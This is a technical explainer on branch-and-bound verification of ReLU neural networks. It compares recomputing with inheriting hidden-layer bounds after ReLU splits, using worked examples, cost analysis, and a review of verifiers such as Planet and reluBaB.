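# Recomputing or inheriting hidden-layer bounds after ReLU splits in branch-and-bound neural network verification

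## Hidden-layer bounds, ReLU relaxations and splits

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only a sample. The usual example is robustness, which requires an image classifier to keep its label for every image that differs from a given one by at most some small ε in each pixel. Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Branch and bound, one family of exact methods, splits the problem into subproblems by fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off, and computes a quick-to-compute bound on the output for each subproblem. The output bound depends on a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron, and a split can leave these looser than they need to be. A verifier can recompute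 them after each split or keep using the old ones. Both choices give correct answers, but it is not obvious which finishes first.

### The verification problem

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce every property to one question about one number. If the property is a linear inequality on the network's outputs, such as c·y > b, they append a final layer with weights c and bias −b. The property then holds exactly when the new scalar output f is positive on the whole input set. Several inequalities joined by "and" or "or" become max-pooling layers, which ReLUs can express in turn. So the problem is to show that

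min f(x) > 0 over all x in the input box.

An input with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample. Finding the exact minimum of f is NP-hard for ReLU networks, but any positive lower bound on it proves the property. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may just be loose.

A hidden ReLU takes a value z and outputs h = max(0, z). The neuron's hidden-layer bounds, also called intermediate or pre-activation bounds, are numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every network input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and h = z; if u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. In both cases the neuron behaves as a linear function and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the bounds don't determine whether the ReLU is on or off, and the neuron is called unstable.

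A network small enough to work through by hand is useful here. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers:

- first hidden layer: z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- second hidden layer: z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1
- output: f = 2.2 − h₃

The true minimum of f is 0.2, reached wherever x₁ = 1. The property holds, with little room to spare.

### The triangle relaxation

An unstable ReLU has a kink at zero, and the kink is what makes the minimum hard to find. The standard remedy is a relaxation, a set of linear inequalities that encloses the ReLU's graph between l and u. The tightest one for a single neuron is a triangle, whose corners De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, give as (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its three sides are

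h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle has a base of length |l| on the horizontal axis and a height of u, so its area is u|l|/2. This area is a reasonable measure of how loose the relaxation is, and it depends only on the hidden-layer bounds. Halving both bounds reduces the area to a quarter. If either bound reaches zero, the area is zero and the neuron is stable. Tightening the bounds also produces a triangle that lies inside the original, so it can only remove spurious points from the relaxed network.

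Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns minimising f into a linear program (LP), in which both the function to minimise and the constraints are linear. A general LP solver can solve it, but slowly on large networks. Bound propagation takes less computation.

### One backward pass of CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps the triangle's upper line but only one line below the ReLU, h ≥ az, with a slope a anywhere from 0 to 1. CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines, until only a linear function of the input remains. For a lower bound on f, it uses the lower line when the coefficient of h is positive and the upper line when it is negative.

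For the small network, the input box directly gives first-layer bounds of [−3, 3] for z₁ and [−2, 2] for z₂. In the pass below, we assume for now that z₃ lies in [−1, 3].

1. The output is f = 2.2 − h₃. The coefficient of h₃ is negative, so the upper line applies: h₃ ≤ 3(z₃ + 1)/4. This gives f ≥ 1.45 − 0.75z₃.
2. Substituting z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1 gives f ≥ 2.2 − 0.75h₁ − 0.75h₂.
3. Both coefficients are negative again. The upper lines are h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1.5 and h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1, and they give f ≥ 0.325 − 0.375z₁ − 0.375z₂.
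4. Substituting the first layer gives f ≥ 0.325 − 1.125x₁. The terms in x₂ cancel.

The last step is to concretise this linear function, which means turning it into a number by minimising it over the box. Each input can be set separately, to its upper end if its coefficient is negative and to its lower end if its coefficient is positive. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the minimum of a·x + c is a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …), so no solver is needed. Here x₁ = 1 gives f ≥ −0.8. The true minimum is 0.2, so the relaxed bound is 1 too low and does not prove the property.

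The same procedure, applied to z₃ instead of f, gives the bounds on z₃. For the upper bound, it uses the upper lines of h₁ and h₂ to get z₃ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5, hence u = 3. Plain interval arithmetic, which adds the largest values of h₁ and h₂ separately, gives 4, and the true maximum is 2. The lower bound depends on the slope a. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For z₁ and z₂, both slopes give the same area, but slope 0 gives z₃ ≥ −1 while slope 1 gives only z₃ ≥ −4. The rule is therefore a heuristic, and later verifiers tune the slopes by gradient ascent. The figures here use slope 0.

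The bounds on z₁ and z₂ have to be computed before those on z₃, because drawing the lines for h₁ and h₂ requires numerical values of l and u for z₁ and z₂. Drawing the line for h₃ likewise requires values for z₃. In a deeper network, the bounds of layer k depend in this way on those of every earlier layer, so a verifier works forward one layer at a time and runs a backward pass from each. De Palma and colleagues describe this as running the bounding algorithm on a series of subnetworks, twice for every hidden neuron, and warn that it can easily become the bottleneck. A change to one neuron's bounds can therefore alter every bound downstream of it.

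### The branch-and-bound loop

When the first bound is negative, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the split constraint z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Every input of the original problem satisfies at least one of these constraints, so proving the property on both subproblems proves it for the original problem.

In the general scheme of Bunel and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It removes one (their own method picks the one with the lowest bound), splits it, and computes a lower bound on f for each child. It prunes a child if the bound is positive or if no input satisfies the child's constraints, and otherwise adds the child to the list. The verifier also evaluates the real network at promising points, such as the minimiser of the relaxed problem, because a single input with f(x) ≤ 0 disproves the property. The search ends when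 the list is empty or the verifier finds a counterexample.

The subproblems form a tree with the original problem at the root. Each subproblem carries all the split constraints on the path from the root to it. The number of subproblems the search must visit depends on which neurons the verifier splits and on how tight the bounds are. The choice between recomputing and inheriting hidden-layer bounds affects this tightness.

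### What a split changes

Splitting the small network on z₁ gives two subproblems. The one with z₁ ≤ 0 differs from the parent problem in three ways, and a verifier may use one, two or all of these differences.

In this half, h₁ is exactly zero, so the split neuron has no relaxation error, whereas the parent's relaxation was a triangle of area 4.5. This improvement doesn't require changing any other neuron's bounds. With z₂ still in [−2, 2] and z₃ still in [−1, 3], the backward pass now gives f ≥ 0.7.

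The split can also tighten bounds in later layers. The upper bound of 3 on z₃ allowed for a contribution from h₁ that the split removes. A fresh pass from z₃ gives z₃ ≤ z₂/2, so u falls to 1. This lowers the upper line for h₃ and raises the output bound to 1.2. Only later layers benefit, so the bounds on z₂ stay the same, because z₂ is in the same layer as z₁ and does not depend on h₁.

Finally, the split constraint shrinks the set of feasible inputs. The inequality z₁ ≤ 0 means that 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ cannot exceed 0.5. That cuts a quarter off the input box, and a smaller box can tighten the bounds of any neuron in the network. Here the upper bound of z₂ falls from 2 to 1.5, although z₁ is not an input to z₂. The upper bound u of z₃ then falls to 0.5, and the output bound reaches 1.7, which is the exact minimum in this half. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) treats the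 constraint from a first-layer split as a linear inequality on the input and looks for the smallest box containing the inputs that satisfy it.

| Subproblem and bounds used | Bounds on z₂ | Bounds on z₃ | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, no split | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] | −0.8 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, other bounds inherited | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] | 0.7 |
| The same, with z₁ ≤ 0 enforced in the final step | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] | 0.89 |
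| z₃ recomputed with h₁ = 0 | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] | 1.2 |
| z₂ and z₃ recomputed on the smaller box | [−2, 1.5] | [−1, 0.5] | 1.7 |

In the middle row of the table, the verifier keeps the existing hidden-layer bounds but still imposes the split constraint when it minimises the output. In an LP, this only means adding one more inequality. It tightens the output bound less than recomputing does, because the triangles keep their old size, but it does not require new bounds for any hidden neuron.

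Plain CROWN concretises over the whole input box, so it gains nothing when split constraints shrink the input set. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs x and y in [−1, 1], where CROWN bounds a ReLU input x + y by [−2, 2] and cannot use the constraint x − y ≥ 0 from another split. Using the constraint would not tighten these bounds, since x = y = 1 and x = y = −1 both satisfy it, but it would raise the lower bound of x − 2y from −3 to −1. *Beta-CROWN* accounts for split constraints by attaching an optimisable multiplier, β, to each one inside the backward pass.

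Splits in later layers can also tighten bounds in earlier layers, though the tighter bounds may be hard for a verifier to compute. In the small network, requiring z₃ ≥ 0 leaves only inputs with x₁ ≥ 0, which raises the lower bounds of z₁ and z₂, one layer back, to −1. A first-layer split gives an exact inequality on the input, but z₃ is not a linear function of the input, so the verifier has to use a relaxation to turn z₃ ≥ 0 into an inequality on x. The root's relaxation gives z₃ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5, so z₃ ≥ 0 implies only x₁ ≥ −1, which does not shrink the input box.

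### Why inheriting is sound, and why the search still ends

A child subproblem that inherits bounds uses the hidden-layer bounds of its parent (or of the root) unchanged, except at the split neuron, where zero replaces the upper bound u in one half and the lower bound l in the other. This is sound because the parent's bounds hold for every input in the parent's feasible set, which contains the child's. Every relaxation built on them therefore still encloses its ReLU, and the resulting output bound is still below the true minimum. The bound may be loose, which can prevent the verifier from pruning a subproblem but can never make it prune one that contains a counterexample.

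De Palma and colleagues note that a child's output bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as its parent's. With an LP this is automatic, because the child's constraints include the parent's. A CROWN pass with heuristic slopes can give a lower bound than the parent's, because a split may change the signs of the coefficients and hence the choice of lines. In that case the verifier keeps the parent's value, which is valid for the child for the same reason inherited bounds are.

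Soundness alone does not guarantee that the search reaches an answer. The search can still reach one with loose inherited bounds, because hidden-layer bounds matter only while some neuron is relaxed. With N unstable neurons at the root, each path has at most N splits and the tree has at most 2^N leaves. At a leaf, every ReLU is linear, so f is a linear function of the input and there are no triangle relaxations left that depend on l and u. The verifier then has to minimise f over the box under the split constraints. If it solves this problem exactly, it either closes the leaf with a positive minimum, shows that the leaf is empty, or finds a counterexample.

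In the other half of the small network, where z₁ ≥ 0, the output bound stays at −0.8 with inherited bounds. Splitting on z₂ gives two children with bounds of −0.05, just short of a proof, because the line for h₃ still uses the root's upper bound of 3 when the true maximum is 2. Splitting both children on z₃ removes that line and gives bounds of 0.2 and 2.2, which completes the proof after nine subproblems, including the root. A verifier that recomputes the bounds on z₃ would have proved both children of the z₂ split with a bound of 0.2 and needed five subproblems.

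Without the condition on the final step, the verifier can fail to prove a true property even after splitting every neuron. For example, take f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5 with x between −1 and 1. In the half where the ReLU is on, f(x) = x + 0.5, and its minimum under x ≥ 0 is 0.5. A bounding step that ignores the split constraint minimises over the whole box and returns −0.5, with no neuron left to split. Infeasible subproblems can cause the same failure. Inherited bounds make them more common because the verifier still treats some neurons as unstable after earlier splits have decided their phase, and splitting such a neuron usually creates one empty child. CROWN by itself cannot detect that the child is empty. Wang and colleagues therefore point out that CROWN combined with branch and bound is not a complete verifier unless something else, such as an LP solver, checks the split constraints.

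## What recomputing can gain and what it costs

In the small network above, the half with z₁ ≤ 0 improved partly because the verifier enforced the split constraint and partly because it recomputed bounds. A second network of the same size separates the two effects, because its split constraints never decide whether a subproblem closes. The inputs x₁ and x₂ again lie between −1 and 1, and a, b and c are the values entering the three hidden ReLUs:

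- first hidden layer: a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂
- second hidden layer: c = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 2.2
- output: f = 0.3 − ReLU(c)

The sum ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) never exceeds 2, because it equals 2x₁ when both ReLUs are on and a or b alone when only one is on. So c is at most −0.2, the last ReLU is always off, and f is 0.3 everywhere. A verifier only needs to show that c is small enough to prove f > 0.

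### The worked example

At the root, a and b both lie in [−2, 2]. Their upper lines are ReLU(a) ≤ a/2 + 1 and ReLU(b) ≤ b/2 + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2, at most 3. With lower lines of slope 0, the sum is at least 0. The bounds on c are therefore [−2.2, 0.8], and c looks unstable. Its upper line is ReLU(c) ≤ 0.8(c + 2.2)/3, and since c + 2.2 is just the sum of the first two ReLUs, the output bound takes a simple form:

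f ≥ 0.3 − (4/15)(ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)).

With the sum at 3 this gives f ≥ −0.5, so the verifier has to split.

Suppose the verifier splits on a. In the child a ≤ 0, ReLU(a) is zero and ReLU(b) can still reach 2. If the verifier inherits the bounds on c, it keeps the same upper line and gets f ≥ −0.233, which leaves the child unverified. Enforcing a ≤ 0 in the final step doesn't help, because the minimum is at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where a = 0 and the constraint already holds.

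A verifier that recomputes bounds runs one more backward pass, starting from c, and finds c ≤ b/2 + 1 − 2.2 ≤ −0.2. The ReLU on c is now stably off, so f = 0.3 and the child subproblem is proved.

The child a ≥ 0 is less rewarding. There ReLU(a) = a, and the sum is at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which still reaches 3. Recomputing leaves the upper bound on c at 0.8 and the output bound at −0.5, for the same work as in the other child. Either verifier has to split again, this time on b, and then the recomputed upper bound on c is −0.2 in both halves. The whole search takes five nodes:

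```
Recomputing: 5 nodes

root              f ≥ −0.5     open
├─ a ≤ 0          f ≥  0.3     proved
└─ a ≥ 0          f ≥ −0.5     open
   ├─ b ≤ 0       f ≥  0.3     proved
   └─ b ≥ 0       f ≥  0.3     proved
```

With inherited bounds, the three leaves of this tree all stay open at −0.233, and each needs a further split on c:

```
Inheriting, same split order: 11 nodes

root              f ≥ −0.5     open
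├─ a ≤ 0          f ≥ −0.233   open
│  ├─ c ≤ 0       f ≥  0.3     proved
│  └─ c ≥ 0       f ≥  0.5     proved
└─ a ≥ 0          f ≥ −0.5     open
   ├─ b ≤ 0       f ≥ −0.233   open
   │  ├─ c ≤ 0    f ≥  0.3     proved
   │  └─ c ≥ 0    f ≥  0.5     proved
   └─ b ≥ 0       f ≥ −0.233   open
      ├─ c ≤ 0    f ≥  0.3     proved
      └─ c ≥ 0    f ≥  0.5     proved
```

Splitting on b before c in the half a ≤ 0 as well would bring the total to 13. The three leaves with c ≥ 0 contain no inputs. The search visits them only because the root's upper bound of 0.8 allows c ≥ 0.

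A different split order recovers most of the loss without any recomputing. If the verifier splits on c first, the half c ≤ 0 closes at once, and the other half no longer needs an upper line for c:

```
Inheriting, c split first: 7 nodes

root              f ≥ −0.5     open
├─ c ≤ 0          f ≥  0.3     proved
└─ c ≥ 0          f ≥ −0.5     open
   ├─ a ≤ 0       f ≥  0.5     proved
   └─ a ≥ 0       f ≥ −0.5     open
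      ├─ b ≤ 0    f ≥  0.5     proved
      └─ b ≥ 0    f ≥  0.5     proved
```

If a verifier splits on c first, it visits the same seven nodes when it recomputes. Recomputing therefore saves six nodes under the other order but none under this one, because splitting on c removes the only relaxation that used the bounds on c. Finding the better order in advance is not easy. De Palma and colleagues pick, from a shortlist, the split whose weaker child has the highest lower bound. Here that rule produces a tie, because the weaker child's lower bound is −0.5 whether the verifier splits on a, b or c.

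### Keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds

Recomputing can also make a bound worse. In the child a ≥ 0, the lower bound on c comes from ReLU(a) = a and ReLU(b) ≥ 0, which give c ≥ a − 2.2. Plain CROWN minimises this over the whole input box, including the corner where a = −2, and returns −4.2. The inherited bound of −2.2 is tighter because the root used ReLU(a) ≥ 0, which holds everywhere. The child's replacement, ReLU(a) = a, is exact where a ≥ 0 but much too low in the part of the box that the split has excluded.

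Both −2.2 and −4.2 are valid lower bounds for c, but −4.2 nearly doubles the area of the triangle for c, from 0.88 to 1.68. The output bound in this child happens to stay at −0.5. One level down, the output bound of the child b ≤ 0 drops from −0.233 to −0.34 if it inherits [−4.2, 0.8] instead of [−2.2, 0.8].

The remedy is to keep the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. This is sound because the old and the new bounds both hold for every input in the child. *Clip-and-Verify* applies the same rule to the input box, moving an end of an input's interval only when the new value is tighter. De Palma and colleagues use the rule at the root, taking the tighter bounds from CROWN and an older propagation method at each layer.

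Combining old and new bounds can also show that a subproblem is empty. In the seven-node tree, the node with c ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0 inherits a lower bound of 0 on c, and recomputing gives an upper bound of −0.2. No value of c satisfies both, so the verifier can prune the node before it bounds the output.

Including the split constraint a ≥ 0 in the pass can also avoid the −4.2. When a ≥ 0, subtracting βa for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the right-hand side, so c ≥ a − 2.2 − βa. At β = 1 the terms in a cancel and the bound is −2.2 again. Here β is the multiplier of Wang and colleagues, applied to a hidden neuron instead of the output. It still has to be tuned, and at β = 0 the pass is plain CROWN, so a verifier that stops tuning early still needs to compare the new bound with the old one.

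### Counting the cost

In the example, recomputing required two extra bounds for one neuron. Real networks have thousands of hidden neurons, so each node requires correspondingly more computation.

A backward pass for a single bound multiplies one row of coefficients by one weight matrix per layer. In a network with 5 hidden layers where every layer, including the input, has width 100, the pass for the output bound starts above the fifth hidden layer and takes 5 row-by-matrix products. A pass for a neuron in layer k starts with that neuron's own row of weights and takes k − 1 products.

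Now suppose the split is in the first layer and the verifier recomputes everything after it. One neuron in each of layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 products for one bound. With 100 neurons per layer and two bounds per neuron, the total is 2,000 products, or 400 times the cost of the output bound. (There are 800 hidden-layer bounds, but their passes are on average half as long.)

For width n and D hidden layers, the same sum gives nD(D − 1) products against D. The ratio is

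n(D − 1), or width × (depth − 1).

The ratio grows in proportion to the width and almost in proportion to the depth. Ten hidden layers of width 100 give a ratio of 900, and five layers of width 1,000 give 4,000. The output side doesn't grow with width in the same way, because the output is always one number and needs one row.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, give the general form of this count for MN-BaB, a verifier that recomputes hidden-layer bounds after each split. A split in layer k costs

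2dₖ₊₁Cₖ₊₁ + 2dₖ₊₂Cₖ₊₂ + … + 2d_L C_L,

where dᵢ is the number of neurons in layer i, Cᵢ is the cost of a pass back from layer i to the input, and L is the last layer. The factor 2 covers the lower and the upper bound. They measure Cᵢ in floating-point operations. A fully connected layer adds as many operations as its weight matrix has entries, and a convolutional layer adds its number of neurons times the square of its kernel size.

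### What lowers the ratio

The ratio of 400 applies when the split is in the first layer, the verifier recomputes bounds for every later neuron, and the output bound takes a single pass. In practice, a verifier can do better on all three counts.

Stable neurons don't need new bounds, because they stay stable in every descendant and have no relaxation to tighten. If only 10 neurons in each layer of the 100-wide network are unstable, recomputing takes 200 products instead of 2,000. *Clip-and-Verify* describes a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 (13 to 26 per cent) are unstable, so skipping the stable ones removes most of the passes. Recomputing the rest is still slow. In the same example, the paper gives a time of 10 seconds per subproblem for full recomputing and 0.3 seconds for a faster update.

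The amount of recomputation also depends on which layer is split. Unless the verifier uses split constraints to tighten earlier layers, a split can change bounds only in later layers. In the 100-wide network, recomputing after a split in layers 1 to 5 takes 2,000, 1,800, 1,400, 800 and 0 products, respectively. The number falls slowly at first because the longest passes start from the last layers, which nearly every split affects.

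The effect is much stronger in convolutional networks because they narrow towards the output. ConvBig, one of the networks that Ferrari and colleagues test on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes), has 62,464 hidden neurons, 32,768 of them in the first layer. The layer sizes imply that a first-layer split can affect 59,392 later bounds, whereas a split in the fourth and last convolutional layer affects only the 2,048 bounds in the two fully connected layers after it.

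Ferrari and colleagues take this into account when choosing a split. They divide each candidate's estimated improvement by the computation its new bounds would require, and pick the candidate with the highest ratio. On ResNet6-B, one of their residual networks for CIFAR-10, this cut the average time per image from 52.0 to 37.8 seconds and raised the number of verified images from 65 to 67 out of 100. A split in a late layer requires little recomputation because it changes few hidden-layer bounds, but this also limits how much recomputing can help. Splitting on c first in the worked example is the extreme case.

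Many verifiers tune slopes and multipliers by gradient ascent, repeating the output-bound pass at every step. With 20 steps, the output bound takes 100 products rather than 5. Recomputing all hidden-layer bounds with a single pass each then takes 20 times as many products as the output bound, rather than 400 times as many.

This helps only if the verifier computes each hidden-layer bound in one pass. If it tunes these bounds for 20 steps as well, the ratio goes back to 400, and the number of variables also becomes a problem. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, each hidden bound has its own slope for every unstable neuron in the layers before it. For the 100-wide network with every neuron unstable, that makes 200,000 slopes. In practice, both they and Ferrari and colleagues share one set of slopes among a layer's lower bounds and another among its upper bounds, which would reduce the number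 to 2,000. Sharing does not reduce the number of row-by-matrix products, because every bound still needs its own row.

Parallel hardware shortens the elapsed time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The bounds within one layer don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process them together as rows of a matrix, but it still has to process the layers in order. In the runs where they update hidden-layer bounds, De Palma and colleagues batch over subproblems as well as neurons and compute up to 45,000 bounds at once.

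Recomputing hidden-layer bounds uses GPU capacity that could go to other subproblems. At the start of a search there is only one node and most of the GPU would otherwise be idle, so recomputing may add little time. Once thousands of subproblems are waiting, each hidden-layer bound is computed in place of an output bound for another subproblem. Memory also limits how many subproblems fit in a batch. Ferrari and colleagues set the batch size by the layer of the split, and for their network ResNet6-A it ranges from 4 subproblems for the earliest layers to 100 for the last.

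### The break-even rule

Suppose a node with inherited bounds takes time t, and recomputing raises this to rt. If the search visits N nodes when it inherits and M nodes when it recomputes, recomputing finishes first when

M × r < N, or N/M > r.

Recomputing saves time overall only if it shrinks the tree by more than r, the factor by which it slows down each node. A full binary tree of depth d has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, so removing one level roughly halves it, and recomputing must remove more than about log₂ r levels. Each node also needs its output bound, so r is one more than the ratio counted above. For the 100-wide network, r is 401, so recomputing must remove more than about 8.6 levels.

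| 100-wide network, 5 hidden layers | Products for hidden-layer bounds | Products for output bound | r | Levels to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer split, all later neurons | 2,000 | 5 | 401 | 8.6 |
| Split in layer 4 | 800 | 5 | 161 | 7.3 |
| First-layer split, 10 unstable neurons per layer | 200 | 5 | 41 | 5.4 |
| First-layer split, 20 steps on the output bound | 2,000 | 100 | 21 | 4.4 |
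| 10 unstable neurons per layer and 20 steps | 200 | 100 | 3 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the number of levels that recomputing has to remove depends on the setting. Two are enough when there are few unstable neurons and the output bound is heavily tuned, but about nine are needed when each output bound takes a single pass and there is no selection of neurons.

In the worked example, r is only 2, because the output bound takes two products and the two bounds on c take one each. Recomputing shrinks the tree from 11 nodes to 5, a factor of 2.2, so it should take slightly less work than inheriting. If the verifier runs every pass in full, recomputing needs 20 products and inheriting needs 24, counting the root's bounds on c in both. Inheriting with c split first needs only 16, even though its tree has more nodes than the tree with recomputing.

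Recomputing can remove levels from the tree by showing that neurons are stable. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes this as a main use of bound tightening, because a verifier never has to branch on a ReLU whose phase is already known. In a full tree with r = 401, recomputing would have to show that about nine neurons the search would otherwise have split on each path are stable, or tighten the output bounds enough to close nodes about nine levels sooner.

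Real trees are rarely full, and the logarithm then underestimates how many levels recomputing must remove. If one child closes at every split, a tree of depth d is a chain with only 2d + 1 nodes. Removing nine levels saves 18 nodes, however deep the chain is. To shrink the tree by a factor of 401, recomputing would have to reduce its depth by about the same factor.

Ferrari and colleagues reported a large reduction in subproblems but a much smaller reduction in time. Their verifier can add constraints that tie several neurons together, which tightens the bounds but makes each subproblem slower to process. On ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, these constraints reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of between 100 and 1,000. With the same branching heuristic, the average time on ResNet6-A fell only from 247.1 to 212.8 seconds, while the number of verified images rose from 42 to 47 out of 100.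 The averages understate the speed-up because they include images that neither version settled within the 600-second limit. Ferrari and colleagues were testing a tighter relaxation, not comparing recomputed with inherited bounds, but recomputing also tightens bounds and makes each subproblem slower.

The rule compares recomputing at every node with recomputing at none, but a verifier can also decide node by node. With r = 401, recomputing at one node takes as much computation as 400 extra output bounds. If it closes the node, the verifier skips the whole subtree below, which has more than 400 nodes if it is full and at least eight levels deep. Recomputing might therefore reduce total computation higher in the tree, but it can't near the leaves.

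Descendants also inherit the new bounds, so the work of one recomputation is spread over the whole subtree. In a full tree of depth 15, with 65,535 nodes, recomputing only at the 16 nodes on level 4 adds about 10 per cent to the total work, so it saves work overall if it removes more than about a tenth of the tree. However, the size of a subtree is unknown until the verifier has searched it.

De Palma and colleagues face the same uncertainty when they decide how many optimisation steps to use for an output bound, and they estimate the gain in the bound instead of the size of the subtree. They keep a moving average of how much the output bound improves from parent to child, and measure on one early subproblem how much a longer optimisation would improve the bound. They switch to the longer optimisation when its improvement, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter running time to the longer,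 exceeds the average improvement from branching. Splits deep in the tree tend to improve the bound less, so tighter bounding becomes the better use of time there. They apply this test only to the output bound.

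## 2017 to 2020: recomputing hidden-layer bounds at every node

This choice first arose in verifiers for networks with a few hundred neurons, which were small enough that solving an LP for every hidden neuron was practical. The verifiers differed in whether they solved these LPs once, before the search, or again at every node.

### Planet keeps the root's relaxation

Ehlers (2017) introduced the triangle relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* and built it into a verifier called Planet. Planet pairs an LP solver with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula. The SAT solver fixes the phases of the ReLUs one at a time, and the LP solver checks whether the relaxed network still allows a counterexample with those phases. If it doesn't, Planet abandons that branch, as other verifiers do when the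 output bound is positive. It also records which phases caused the conflict so the search never tries the same combination again.

Planet does most of its work on hidden-layer bounds before the search begins. It computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, uses them to build the triangle relaxations, and then uses the LP to minimise and maximise each neuron's value. The new bounds give smaller triangles, which allow tighter bounds, so Planet repeats the process. In Ehlers's experiments, it stops when the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total, or after 5,000 updates if every neuron has been updated at least three times.

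These LPs also include the condition that a counterexample must meet. The resulting bounds hold for every counterexample but not for every input, which is enough because Planet searches only for counterexamples. In the second network above, where c lies in [−2.2, 0.8] at the root, a counterexample must have ReLU(c) ≥ 0.3. The upper line for c then forces c ≥ −1.075. Redrawing the triangle with −1.075 as the lower bound raises that bound to −0.37. One more round makes it positive, which shows without any splitting that the ReLU on c must be on in any counterexample.

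During the search, Planet replaces each ReLU whose phase it has fixed with the matching linear piece and adds the split constraint to the LP. The triangle relaxations of the other neurons still use the hidden-layer bounds inherited from the root, which were computed before the search.

Planet does pass bounds through the network again after each decision, but only to find neurons whose phase now follows from the phases already fixed. This pass takes time linear in the size of the network, much less than an LP call. Marabou and other verifiers also recompute bounds for this purpose. In the second network, fixing a ≤ 0 gives c ≤ 2 − 2.2 = −0.2, so Planet fixes the ReLU on c as off and gains as much as a full recomputation would. But if the upper bound on c had only fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, c would have remained unstable, and Planet would have kept using the triangle with height 0.8.

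Ehlers tested Planet on 500 problems from a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Two general-purpose solvers, Gurobi and Yices, were too slow to be practical on these problems until he gave them the linear constraints that Planet computes before its search. With those constraints, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases. On a digit-recognition network with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a "3" by up to 8 per cent could not turn it into a "4", but it timed out after four hours when the allowed change was 12 per cent.

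### reluBaB recomputes everything

*Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes reluBaB, a verifier that splits ReLUs as Planet does and uses the same triangles, but rebuilds the whole relaxation for each subproblem. It starts a new LP with only the input box and the first layer, minimises and maximises every neuron in that layer, and uses the resulting bounds to add the triangles. It repeats this for each later hidden layer, then minimises the output. A network with 300 hidden neurons can need 600 LPs for the hidden-layer bounds and one more for the output, for each subproblem.

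reluBaB's splitting order suits this procedure because it always splits the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that still has one. Every layer before the split is therefore already linear and has no triangles left to tighten, so only bounds in the same or later layers can still improve.

To show why rebuilding matters, the paper shrinks an input box step by step around its centre, the point where the output is lowest. It computes the output bound once with a rebuilt relaxation and once with the old triangles and only the input bounds changed. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds, and the advantage was larger on a deep network than on a shallow one. The test may overstate what recomputing gains after a ReLU split, because it shrinks the input box directly, whereas a split usually gives the verifier less information about the input.

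### Comparing the two

The comparison used Ehlers's 500 collision problems and the 188 ACAS properties. The network in the collision problems has a max-pooling layer followed by 19 hidden ReLUs. The ACAS networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid each other, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Each verifier had two hours, 20 GB of memory and one processor core per property.

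Most verifiers, including Planet, solved all the collision problems within about 10 seconds, while reluBaB was much slower. Recomputing bounds helps little in such a shallow network because few neurons come after any given split.

On ACAS the result was reversed, and reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet. Bunel and colleagues plot the two curves without stating totals, but they give figures for other verifiers. Reluplex, the best of the earlier methods, solved 149 properties (79.26 per cent) in two hours. BaBSB, which recomputes all hidden-layer bounds but splits the input box instead of the ReLUs, solved 185 (98.40 per cent) in one hour. A simpler version that always halves the longest side of the input box did about as well as reluBaB. On these networks, recomputing bounds mattered more than whether the verifier split inputs or ReLUs.

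On a subset of 20 ACAS properties, reluBaB averaged 1.69 seconds per node and Planet 1.5 milliseconds, a ratio of about 1,100. At those rates, Planet processes 4.8 million nodes in two hours and reluBaB about 4,300. To finish sooner than Planet, reluBaB needed a tree about 1,100 times smaller, so recomputing bounds had to remove the equivalent of about ten levels from a full binary tree.

However, not all of this difference comes from hidden-layer bounds. Planet is written in C++ and uses a free LP solver, GLPK, while reluBaB is written in Python and uses Gurobi, which is potentially faster. Planet reports a counterexample only after it has fixed the phase of every ReLU, and it solved none of the false ACAS properties. reluBaB tests random inputs in each subproblem and can stop as soon as one violates the property. Bunel and colleagues credit reluBaB's lead over Planet to the rebuilt relaxation,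 but this sampling probably accounts for some of the lead on false properties.

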